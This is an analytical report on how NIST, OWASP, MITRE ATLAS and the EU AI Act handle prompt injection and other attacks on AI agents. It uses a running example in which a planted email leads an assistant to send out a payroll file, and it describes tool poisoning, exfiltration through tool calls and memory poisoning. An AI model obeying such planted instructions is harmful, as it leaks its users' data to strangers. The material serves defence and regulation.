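The draft successor of November 2026, Special Publication 2400-102, gives agents much more attention. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, and has a separate index for these attacks. The basic scheme seems unchanged, because the abstract describes it in the same words as the 2025 edition. The abstract also still lists methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, a more modest aim than preventing them.

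The entries in the draft's agent index may change while the draft is open for comment, so a company that needs stable identifiers for contracts or incident reports is safer using the 2025 numbers for now.

### From AI to "super intelligence"

The new draft uses "SI systems" throughout its abstract because the official term has changed, not because of the systems' abilities. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that federal agencies must use the new term and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November.

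NIST therefore uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call "artificial intelligence", including software that screens job applications. The abbreviation "SI" is also awkward because NIST's catalogue of security controls has long used it for "system and information integrity". NIST has not changed its older publications, so both terms will be in use for years.

### No agent controls yet

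That catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains controls for information systems of all kinds, such as keeping logs and restricting access, and many organisations already follow it. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the institute can select the relevant controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

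The catalogue's least-privilege rule, for instance, already covers programs that act on a user's behalf. An overlay for agents could make it more specific by requiring that an agent asked only to read mail have no tool for sending it.

NIST began work on overlays for AI with a concept paper in August 2025 and plans five, covering generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST describes a single agent as a system that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision, and a multi-agent system as several of these working together. Multi-agent systems need their own controls because one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent that reads a stranger's email might pass an instruction planted in it to a second agent, which never received the email and has no indication that the instruction came from a stranger.

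Progress has been slow. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* to comply with the executive order. The only overlay text on the project's page at that point was an annotated outline for predictive systems, dated January. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), also a draft, is broader and lists security outcomes that an organisation should achieve. A company that deploys an agent in December 2026 still has to work out for itself how the catalogue applies.

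### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP updated its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote was still the main basis for the ranking, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from the security company Invicti.

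Prompt injection came first, as it had in the previous editions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the rest of the order:

2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption, meaning uncontrolled use of the model that runs up costs or blocks other users
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
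9. weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which many applications use to find relevant documents
10. improper output handling.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking. The term describes systems that can do damage because they have more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. Improper output handling ranked last, but deployers shouldn't ignore it, because the EchoLeak attack got data out of Microsoft's Copilot through an image address in a displayed answer.

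The incident data would have produced a very different list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that on raw incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. The weight of the vote helps to explain why it still came first. As an illustration, suppose OWASP scored each risk from 0 to 1 on both measures, with $v$ for the vote and $d$ for the incidents, and gave the vote three times as much weight:

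$$\text{score} = 0.75\,v + 0.25\,d$$

Prompt injection then outranks another risk whenever

$$v_{\text{injection}} - v_{\text{other}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,(d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{injection}})$$

A risk that scored 0.6 higher on incidents would still rank below prompt injection if it scored more than 0.2 lower in the vote. These weights are only an example, and OWASP's actual method may differ. But if the vote counts for much more than the incidents, incident scores mostly affect the order of risks that practitioners ranked close together and are unlikely to move a clear favourite out of first place.

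### Why are there so few recorded injections?

OWASP acknowledged the discrepancy. Invicti quotes it as saying that the disagreements between vote and data "taught us more than the agreements did". OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases, and the count understates the risk.

OWASP may be right that hard work on defence keeps prompt injection incidents out of the databases, but the argument needs outside support because it lets a low incident count justify first place, as a high count would have. If the explanation holds, other risks that companies spend heavily to prevent, such as leaks of sensitive information, should also have fewer recorded incidents than practitioners' concern would suggest. Yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' perceptions of leaks correspond closely to the incident record. The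 comparison isn't decisive, because a leak may come to light whatever caused it, while a prompt injection can be hard to recognise even afterwards.

OWASP's explanation also depends on defences working. Filters can stop many fixed attacks, so they may well stop attackers who copy a known text. But adaptive attacks beat all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. If many skilled attackers had tried to get past such defences, more should have succeeded, so the count is probably low partly because few have tried.

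At least three other explanations fit the same data. Victims may not notice an attack, and EchoLeak's victims probably would not have noticed. Attackers may have easier methods, such as using stolen passwords. The records may also undercount injections. A vulnerability database lists flaws in particular products, which don't include a model's general tendency to follow planted text. When an injection leads to a recorded theft, whoever classifies the record could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

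What companies should do depends on which explanation is right. If defences are holding attackers off, companies should keep paying for them. If victims don't notice attacks, better logs are more urgent. If attackers prefer stolen passwords, some of the money should go to protecting passwords. Comparing incident rates at companies with strong and weak defences and counting blocked attempts would help show which explanation is right.

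Ranking prompt injection first is easy to defend as a judgement about what attackers could do, since participants in the public competition that CAISI helped to analyse successfully attacked every model. The ranking has much weaker support as an estimate of how often attacks cause harm.

OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually trick the model into following the wrong instructions. Designers should therefore limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. This advice is consistent with the results of adaptive testing, and it would remain sound even if prompt injections turned out to be rare.

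### OWASP's material for agents

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first entry is goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent to a different goal. The next two are misuse of the agent's tools and abuse of its identity and privileges. The sixth entry, memory and context poisoning, would include the false notes that researchers planted in personal agents by email.

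The separate list is useful because it separates items that the general list groups under two or three headings. A company whose assistant only answers questions can start with the general list. Once the assistant can send mail or remember things between sessions, the company's security team needs both lists.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP says the standard extends its guidance towards run-time enforcement, or checking an agent's actions while it works. Progent, a research system, does this kind of checking by comparing each tool call with a list of rules. A common standard could make such checks easier to add to different products, but someone would still have to decide which actions to allow, and the standard would not correct a badly chosen rule.

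The same announcement includes praise for the standard from WitnessAI, an AI security company that sponsors the OWASP project. Security companies also contribute to OWASP's lists. Their staff see many real systems, but the companies benefit when a risk they sell protection against ranks highly.

OWASP also publishes a crosswalk, a document that maps its risks to established security and compliance frameworks. The crosswalk may save more work than another list of risks would for a company that already has to report against one of those frameworks.

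### Attack steps in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of methods for breaking into ordinary computer systems. Both divide attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting stolen data out, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Security teams use such catalogues to check which steps of an attack they could detect.

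According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the ATLAS catalogue had 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 in November, along with 42 case studies. An update in February 2026 added more techniques for agents.

MITRE developed its first set of agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. In one, the attacker uses an agent's own tools to collect data from an organisation's systems. In another, exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0086), the attacker gets the data out in the inputs of a tool call that looks legitimate, such as one that sends an email, edits a document or updates a customer's record.

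In a third technique, agent tool poisoning (AML.T0110), the attacker changes a tool that the agent already uses, for instance by rewriting its description. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an outside copy of the ATLAS entry, classes the technique under persistence, meaning that the attacker wants to keep a foothold. It lists no mitigations, while PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists eight. PromptRiskDB marks both techniques as "realized", ATLAS's label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

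As of August 2026, ATLAS had no technique named after the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its entry on tool poisoning does mention tools that agents reach through the protocol. Akto, a security company, calls the lack of a named technique a real gap for teams that want to map attacks on such connections, but those teams can find much of what they need in the existing descriptions.

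A "realized" label in ATLAS shows that an attack has happened at least once, but not how often, so ATLAS can't replace a ranking like OWASP's. OWASP's list doesn't describe the steps of an attack, so deployers still need ATLAS for that.

### The stranger's email in each framework

Each framework describes a different part of the attack on the office worker's inbox.

| Framework | Where the attack fits | What the entry adds |
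|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), causing a privacy compromise | A shared name and a description of the attacker |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection, made harmful by excessive agency and ending in sensitive information disclosure | Priorities and design advice |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, then collection of data through the agent's tools, then exfiltration through a tool call | The order of events and the places to detect them |
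| NIST SP 800-53 | Least privilege, information flow enforcement and event logging | Safeguards that an auditor can check |

NIST's taxonomy helps most with planning a test. A stranger who emails a worker can change what the worker's assistant reads but can't access the worker's chat with it, so testers should vary the email and keep the worker's request the same. The taxonomy also covers a case testers might forget, in which the stranger's message only stops the summary from appearing. This is the same attack with the same identifier, but its goal is to disrupt availability. An assistant that refuses to continue whenever it sees a planted instruction would pass the first test but fail this one, because it wouldn't produce the summary.

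Under OWASP's category of excessive agency, deployers should question which tools an assistant has, what it has permission to access, and what it can do without approval. Suppose an attacker gets an assistant that writes summaries to email out payroll files. The assistant doesn't need a tool for sending mail or permission to open those files, and it shouldn't be able to email them without asking. Changing any one of these could stop the theft, although approval works only if the person approving the request reads it carefully.

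ATLAS divides the attack into steps. After the message has fooled the model, the assistant still has to open the salary file and send it. A monitoring program could raise an alarm when the assistant opens the file, since it has no reason to do so when asked to summarise the inbox. If the program missed that, it could still catch an attachment going to an address the company has never written to. The security team can set up both alarms without knowing how the stranger worded the email.

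The controls in SP 800-53 turn these ideas into requirements, but they leave a lot of room for interpretation until NIST publishes its agent overlays. One employer might give the assistant all of the worker's access and consider this least privilege because the assistant acts for her. Another might grant access only to the morning's mail. Both could tell an auditor in good faith that they apply the control, but only the second employer's restriction would have protected the salary file.

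### Which established practices still work

Access control works on agents because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If an assistant's account can't open the payroll folder, no wording in an email will change that. But companies normally give people permissions according to their jobs, and an assistant that borrows a worker's account gets all of that worker's permissions. An attacker's email can then trigger actions that the system correctly records as authorised. An agent therefore needs its own identity, with permissions that fit the current task.

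Least privilege matters more for agents for the same reason. A person with unnecessary access usually has no wish to misuse it and is harder for a stranger to redirect with a few sentences, whereas an agent's unused permissions are available to anyone whose text the agent reads. Those permissions are also easy to overlook, since vendors keep adding tools to connectors that a company has already approved.

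Logging carries over too, but ordinary logs record too little. A log might show that the worker's account opened a file at 9:02 and sent an email at 9:03. To find out why, an investigator needs to know that the assistant did it, what the worker had asked for, and which messages were in the context window at the time. In a memory attack, the message that caused the harm may have arrived weeks earlier, in a different session. Keeping all this text is also risky, because the log becomes another copy of the company's private mail.

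Official guidance on such records is still at an early stage. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility between a model's developer, deployer and users among the areas for future work. In the inbox case, the developer may have the model's records while the employer has the mail logs, so neither could reconstruct the attack alone.

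Patching only partly applies to language models. Ordinary bugs in the software around a model still need patches, and a good patch removes the bug. For example, if a browser extension accepts a forged click, its developer can make it check that a person clicked. But a model's tendency to follow planted text has no single faulty line of code to correct. Training the model to resist one wording may leave others that work, and the next version may be more or less resistant. A company that tested its assistant before a model update therefore knows little about how it will behave afterward.

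In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports replacing the old approach with continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such arguments can show that exceptions exist, but usually not how common they are. The better practical reason to keep testing is that adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed earlier tests.

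Checking input against a fixed grammar is the practice that transfers worst. A web form can require a date to be a four-digit year, a month and a day, and reject everything else. This works because the format of a valid date is set in advance, and no valid date contains a command. The text of an email has no such format. "Please send me the salary file" is an ordinary English sentence whether a manager writes it to payroll or a stranger writes it to the assistant.

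The same kind of check does work on the assistant's tool calls, because they have a fixed format with a separate field for the recipient. Progent's rules check tool calls this way. An employer that already has software for validating web forms could adapt the technique to them, and this would have stopped the salary file from being sent out.

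## What do laws and formal standards require, and can compliance be tested?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, legally requires some AI systems and models to be resistant to attack.

### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

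Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity" somewhat differently from research papers. In the Act, robustness mostly concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), found shortcomings in the provisions on both and tried to connect the legal terms with machine learning research.

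The cybersecurity paragraph requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, which is broad enough to include a planted instruction. A stranger who emails such an instruction to an assistant is clearly an unauthorised third party. A user who jailbreaks a system is a harder case, because the provider has authorised them to use it.

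Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and it requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Neither article requires providers to express this level as an attack success rate.

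### Article 55 and the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from a model's high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, public safety or fundamental rights. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, but the article doesn't specify a result that a model must reach. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

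The office worker's assistant could fall outside both articles. Summarising mail is probably not a high-risk use, and one company's leaked salary file is hardly a systemic risk. The developer of the underlying model may have to run adversarial tests, but these could focus on weapons or cyberattacks and omit planted emails. A regulator could argue that an injection that works on 100,000 assistants is a systemic risk, since the Act's definition covers harm that spreads at scale through the supply chain.

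### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Safeguards against generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
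| Article 15 for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

The second row is new and amounts to a duty to resist certain jailbreaks. The ban covers systems built to make such material. It also covers ordinary image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. The recitals give no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

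High-risk systems already on the market when Article 15 starts to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers can also keep selling new copies of an exempt system. The exemption could discourage providers from making an old system more robust, because the redesign might bring it under all the high-risk duties at once.

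### The code of practice

Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. The code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, makes the article's broad duties more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to set criteria in advance for accepting systemic risks and to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks. Each company writes its own criteria, so two signatories may accept different levels of risk.

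Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, under which a regulator assumes that a provider complies with the law unless shown otherwise. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### Can a standard define "appropriate"?

A harmonised standard does create that presumption. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that a standard on quality management reached that stage in October 2026.

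The cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further behind and is still a draft. It is meant to support Article 15's paragraph on attacks. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long. Other clauses cover adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but the introduction includes the caveat that nobody can eliminate all the risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies the choice in writing. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so providers probably have to set their own limits rather than meet a common one.

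The German standards body DIN (2026) lists 15 July 2026 as the end of public consultation on the draft. Normally a formal vote would follow. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip that vote for AI standards that get a positive response in consultation, and to deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but if experts objected to the testing clauses, providers could be relying on the first version before anyone fixes those clauses.

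A high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard under that law to 18 November 2026.

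ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard that is already final, sets out thirteen principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. It requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, test them before release, log what they do, and grant them only the permissions they need to function. It recommends independent testers but doesn't require them. It also allows for more risk remaining in AI systems even after developers and operators apply controls, and lets operators take cost and their own risk tolerance into account.

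ETSI gives no threshold, so an assessor can check that a company tested its assistant but not whether the result was good enough. ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on security threats to AI, was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC cited it in May 2026. It offers guidance on handling threats, so it isn't designed as a pass-or-fail test either.

### The American consultation

The United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary guidance. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents that make lasting changes outside their own systems. The request did not cover ordinary chatbots. Its questions included how to assess a particular agent, how to restrict the environment it works in, and how to undo its unwanted actions. In February, before the consultation closed,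 NIST started an initiative on standards for agents.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 responses. Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. They regarded indirect prompt injection as the main threat, and several argued for at least one layer of protection that applies fixed rules outside the model.

They disagreed more about who should set rules and how strict those rules should be. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance without detailed requirements, while researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. Many companies wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, but several promoted their own technology as the way to provide them. An association of app developers warned that rules designed around the largest companies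 could shut out small ones.

Wallsten and Lam doubt that voluntary standards stay voluntary. Courts may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was negligent, and government buyers and insurers may require it. This seems likely, so vague wording in a standard could matter even where no law refers to the standard.

Guidance since then has been incomplete. NIST's November draft taxonomy covers attacks on agents in more detail, but by late October NIST had not published its planned security controls for agents.

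### A pass mark for whom?

Suppose a law allowed an agent onto the market only if fewer than 20% of injection attacks succeeded. In Google DeepMind's experiment with a swarm of attackers, Gemini 4 Argon would have passed when the strongest attacker had 150 queries per scenario and failed when it had 320.

The law would therefore have to specify the attacker and the budget. If it named one attacker permanently, developers could train against that attacker, and the test would soon be out of date. If the regulator chose a stronger attacker every year, a product could lose its approval without having changed.

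The product usually changes, though. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model, but only recommends that developers repeat security testing after a major update. Small updates can matter too. More than a third of the chatbot connectors that PromptArmor tracked changed within six weeks. By the end of that period, an assistant might have had different tools from the ones an assessor approved at the start.

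Nor is there an agreed failure rate that counts as acceptable. A deployer could derive one from the harm it is willing to tolerate:

$$\text{ASR}_{\max} = \frac{T}{A \times c}$$

Here $T$ is the tolerable loss per year, $A$ is the number of attacks per year, and $c$ is the cost of each successful one. Suppose an employer can tolerate an average loss of €10,000 a year and expects 100 attacks. If a leaked salary file costs €500,000, at most 0.02% of attacks may succeed. If the worst outcome is a false calendar entry that costs €20 to fix, the employer could tolerate every attack succeeding. A single legal limit for all agents would be far too lax for the first case or needlessly strict for the second. Nobody can estimate $A$ well, either, and attackers will probably try more often if their attacks work.

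Even if everyone agreed on Princeton's range, it would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

independent tests without a single failure. That is 3,000 tests for 99.9% reliability and 300,000 for 99.999%. This calculation also assumes that future inputs resemble the tests, which is reasonable for ordinary use but not for attacks.

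### Scoring a flaw that remains

Software security already has a system for recording flaws. A CVE number identifies a particular flaw in a particular product, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, fits this system well because Microsoft changed the software and the entry could then describe the flaw as fixed.

A model's tendency to obey planted text fits badly into a system that numbers individual vulnerabilities. The tendency affects every product built on the model, and no later version is free of it. Numbering each new wording that worked would create an endless list, but if the whole tendency had a single number, nobody could ever mark it as fixed.

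A related problem is that severity scores don't record how often an attack works. Suppose anyone can exploit a flaw over the internet, without an account or any action by the victim, to read all the data in another component and alter some of it. Under CVSS 3.1, that flaw scores 9.3, the same as EchoLeak. The closest thing to a success rate in the formula is "attack complexity", which can only be low or high. Changing it from low to high lowers the score to 7.5. A developer whose training cut the success rate from 40% to 1% could therefore claim a reduction of 1.8 points at most, and further training wouldn't lower the score.

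Taking away access has a larger effect. If the same assistant couldn't reach any confidential data, the flaw would score 5.8, even if the attack worked every time. Manifold's scores for the flaw in Claude for Chrome are also lower for users who make the extension ask before it acts.

Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for an AI equivalent of the CVE database. To be useful for prompt injection, an entry would need to list the model version, the attacker, the number of attempts and the success rate. Incident reporting also needs adjusting. According to Wallsten and Lam, both Anthropic and Microsoft said existing federal definitions don't fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm.

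### Numbers, paperwork or limits on access

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that a company can document a process thoroughly and still have a weak product. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had published test results showing attack success rates close to zero. An auditor who only checked that tests had been run would have approved them. A threshold at least gives regulators grounds to reject a product and developers a reason to improve it.

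But thresholds also reward doing well on the official test, which may be easier than becoming robust. A requirement to limit access avoids much of this problem. To test ETSI's rule on permissions, an assessor could sign in with the assistant's account and try to open the payroll folder. The attempt either succeeds or fails, and the result doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. The assessor would need to repeat the test only when someone changed the assistant's tools or permissions.

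Limiting an agent's access to tools also reduces the work it can do. ETSI allows whatever permissions a system needs to function, so a vendor can justify broad access by defining its product's function broadly. No limit on access would stop a planted email from distorting a summary.

For severe harms, such as leaked payroll data or unauthorised payments, limits on access are easier to enforce than a maximum attack success rate. Success rates would be more useful as information for buyers. The EU could require providers to state them in the instructions for use, together with the attacker and the number of attempts. Providers would still have an incentive to test against a weak attacker, so the benchmarks that the Commission must encourage under Article 15 would have to specify a strong attacker and be updated regularly with a new one.
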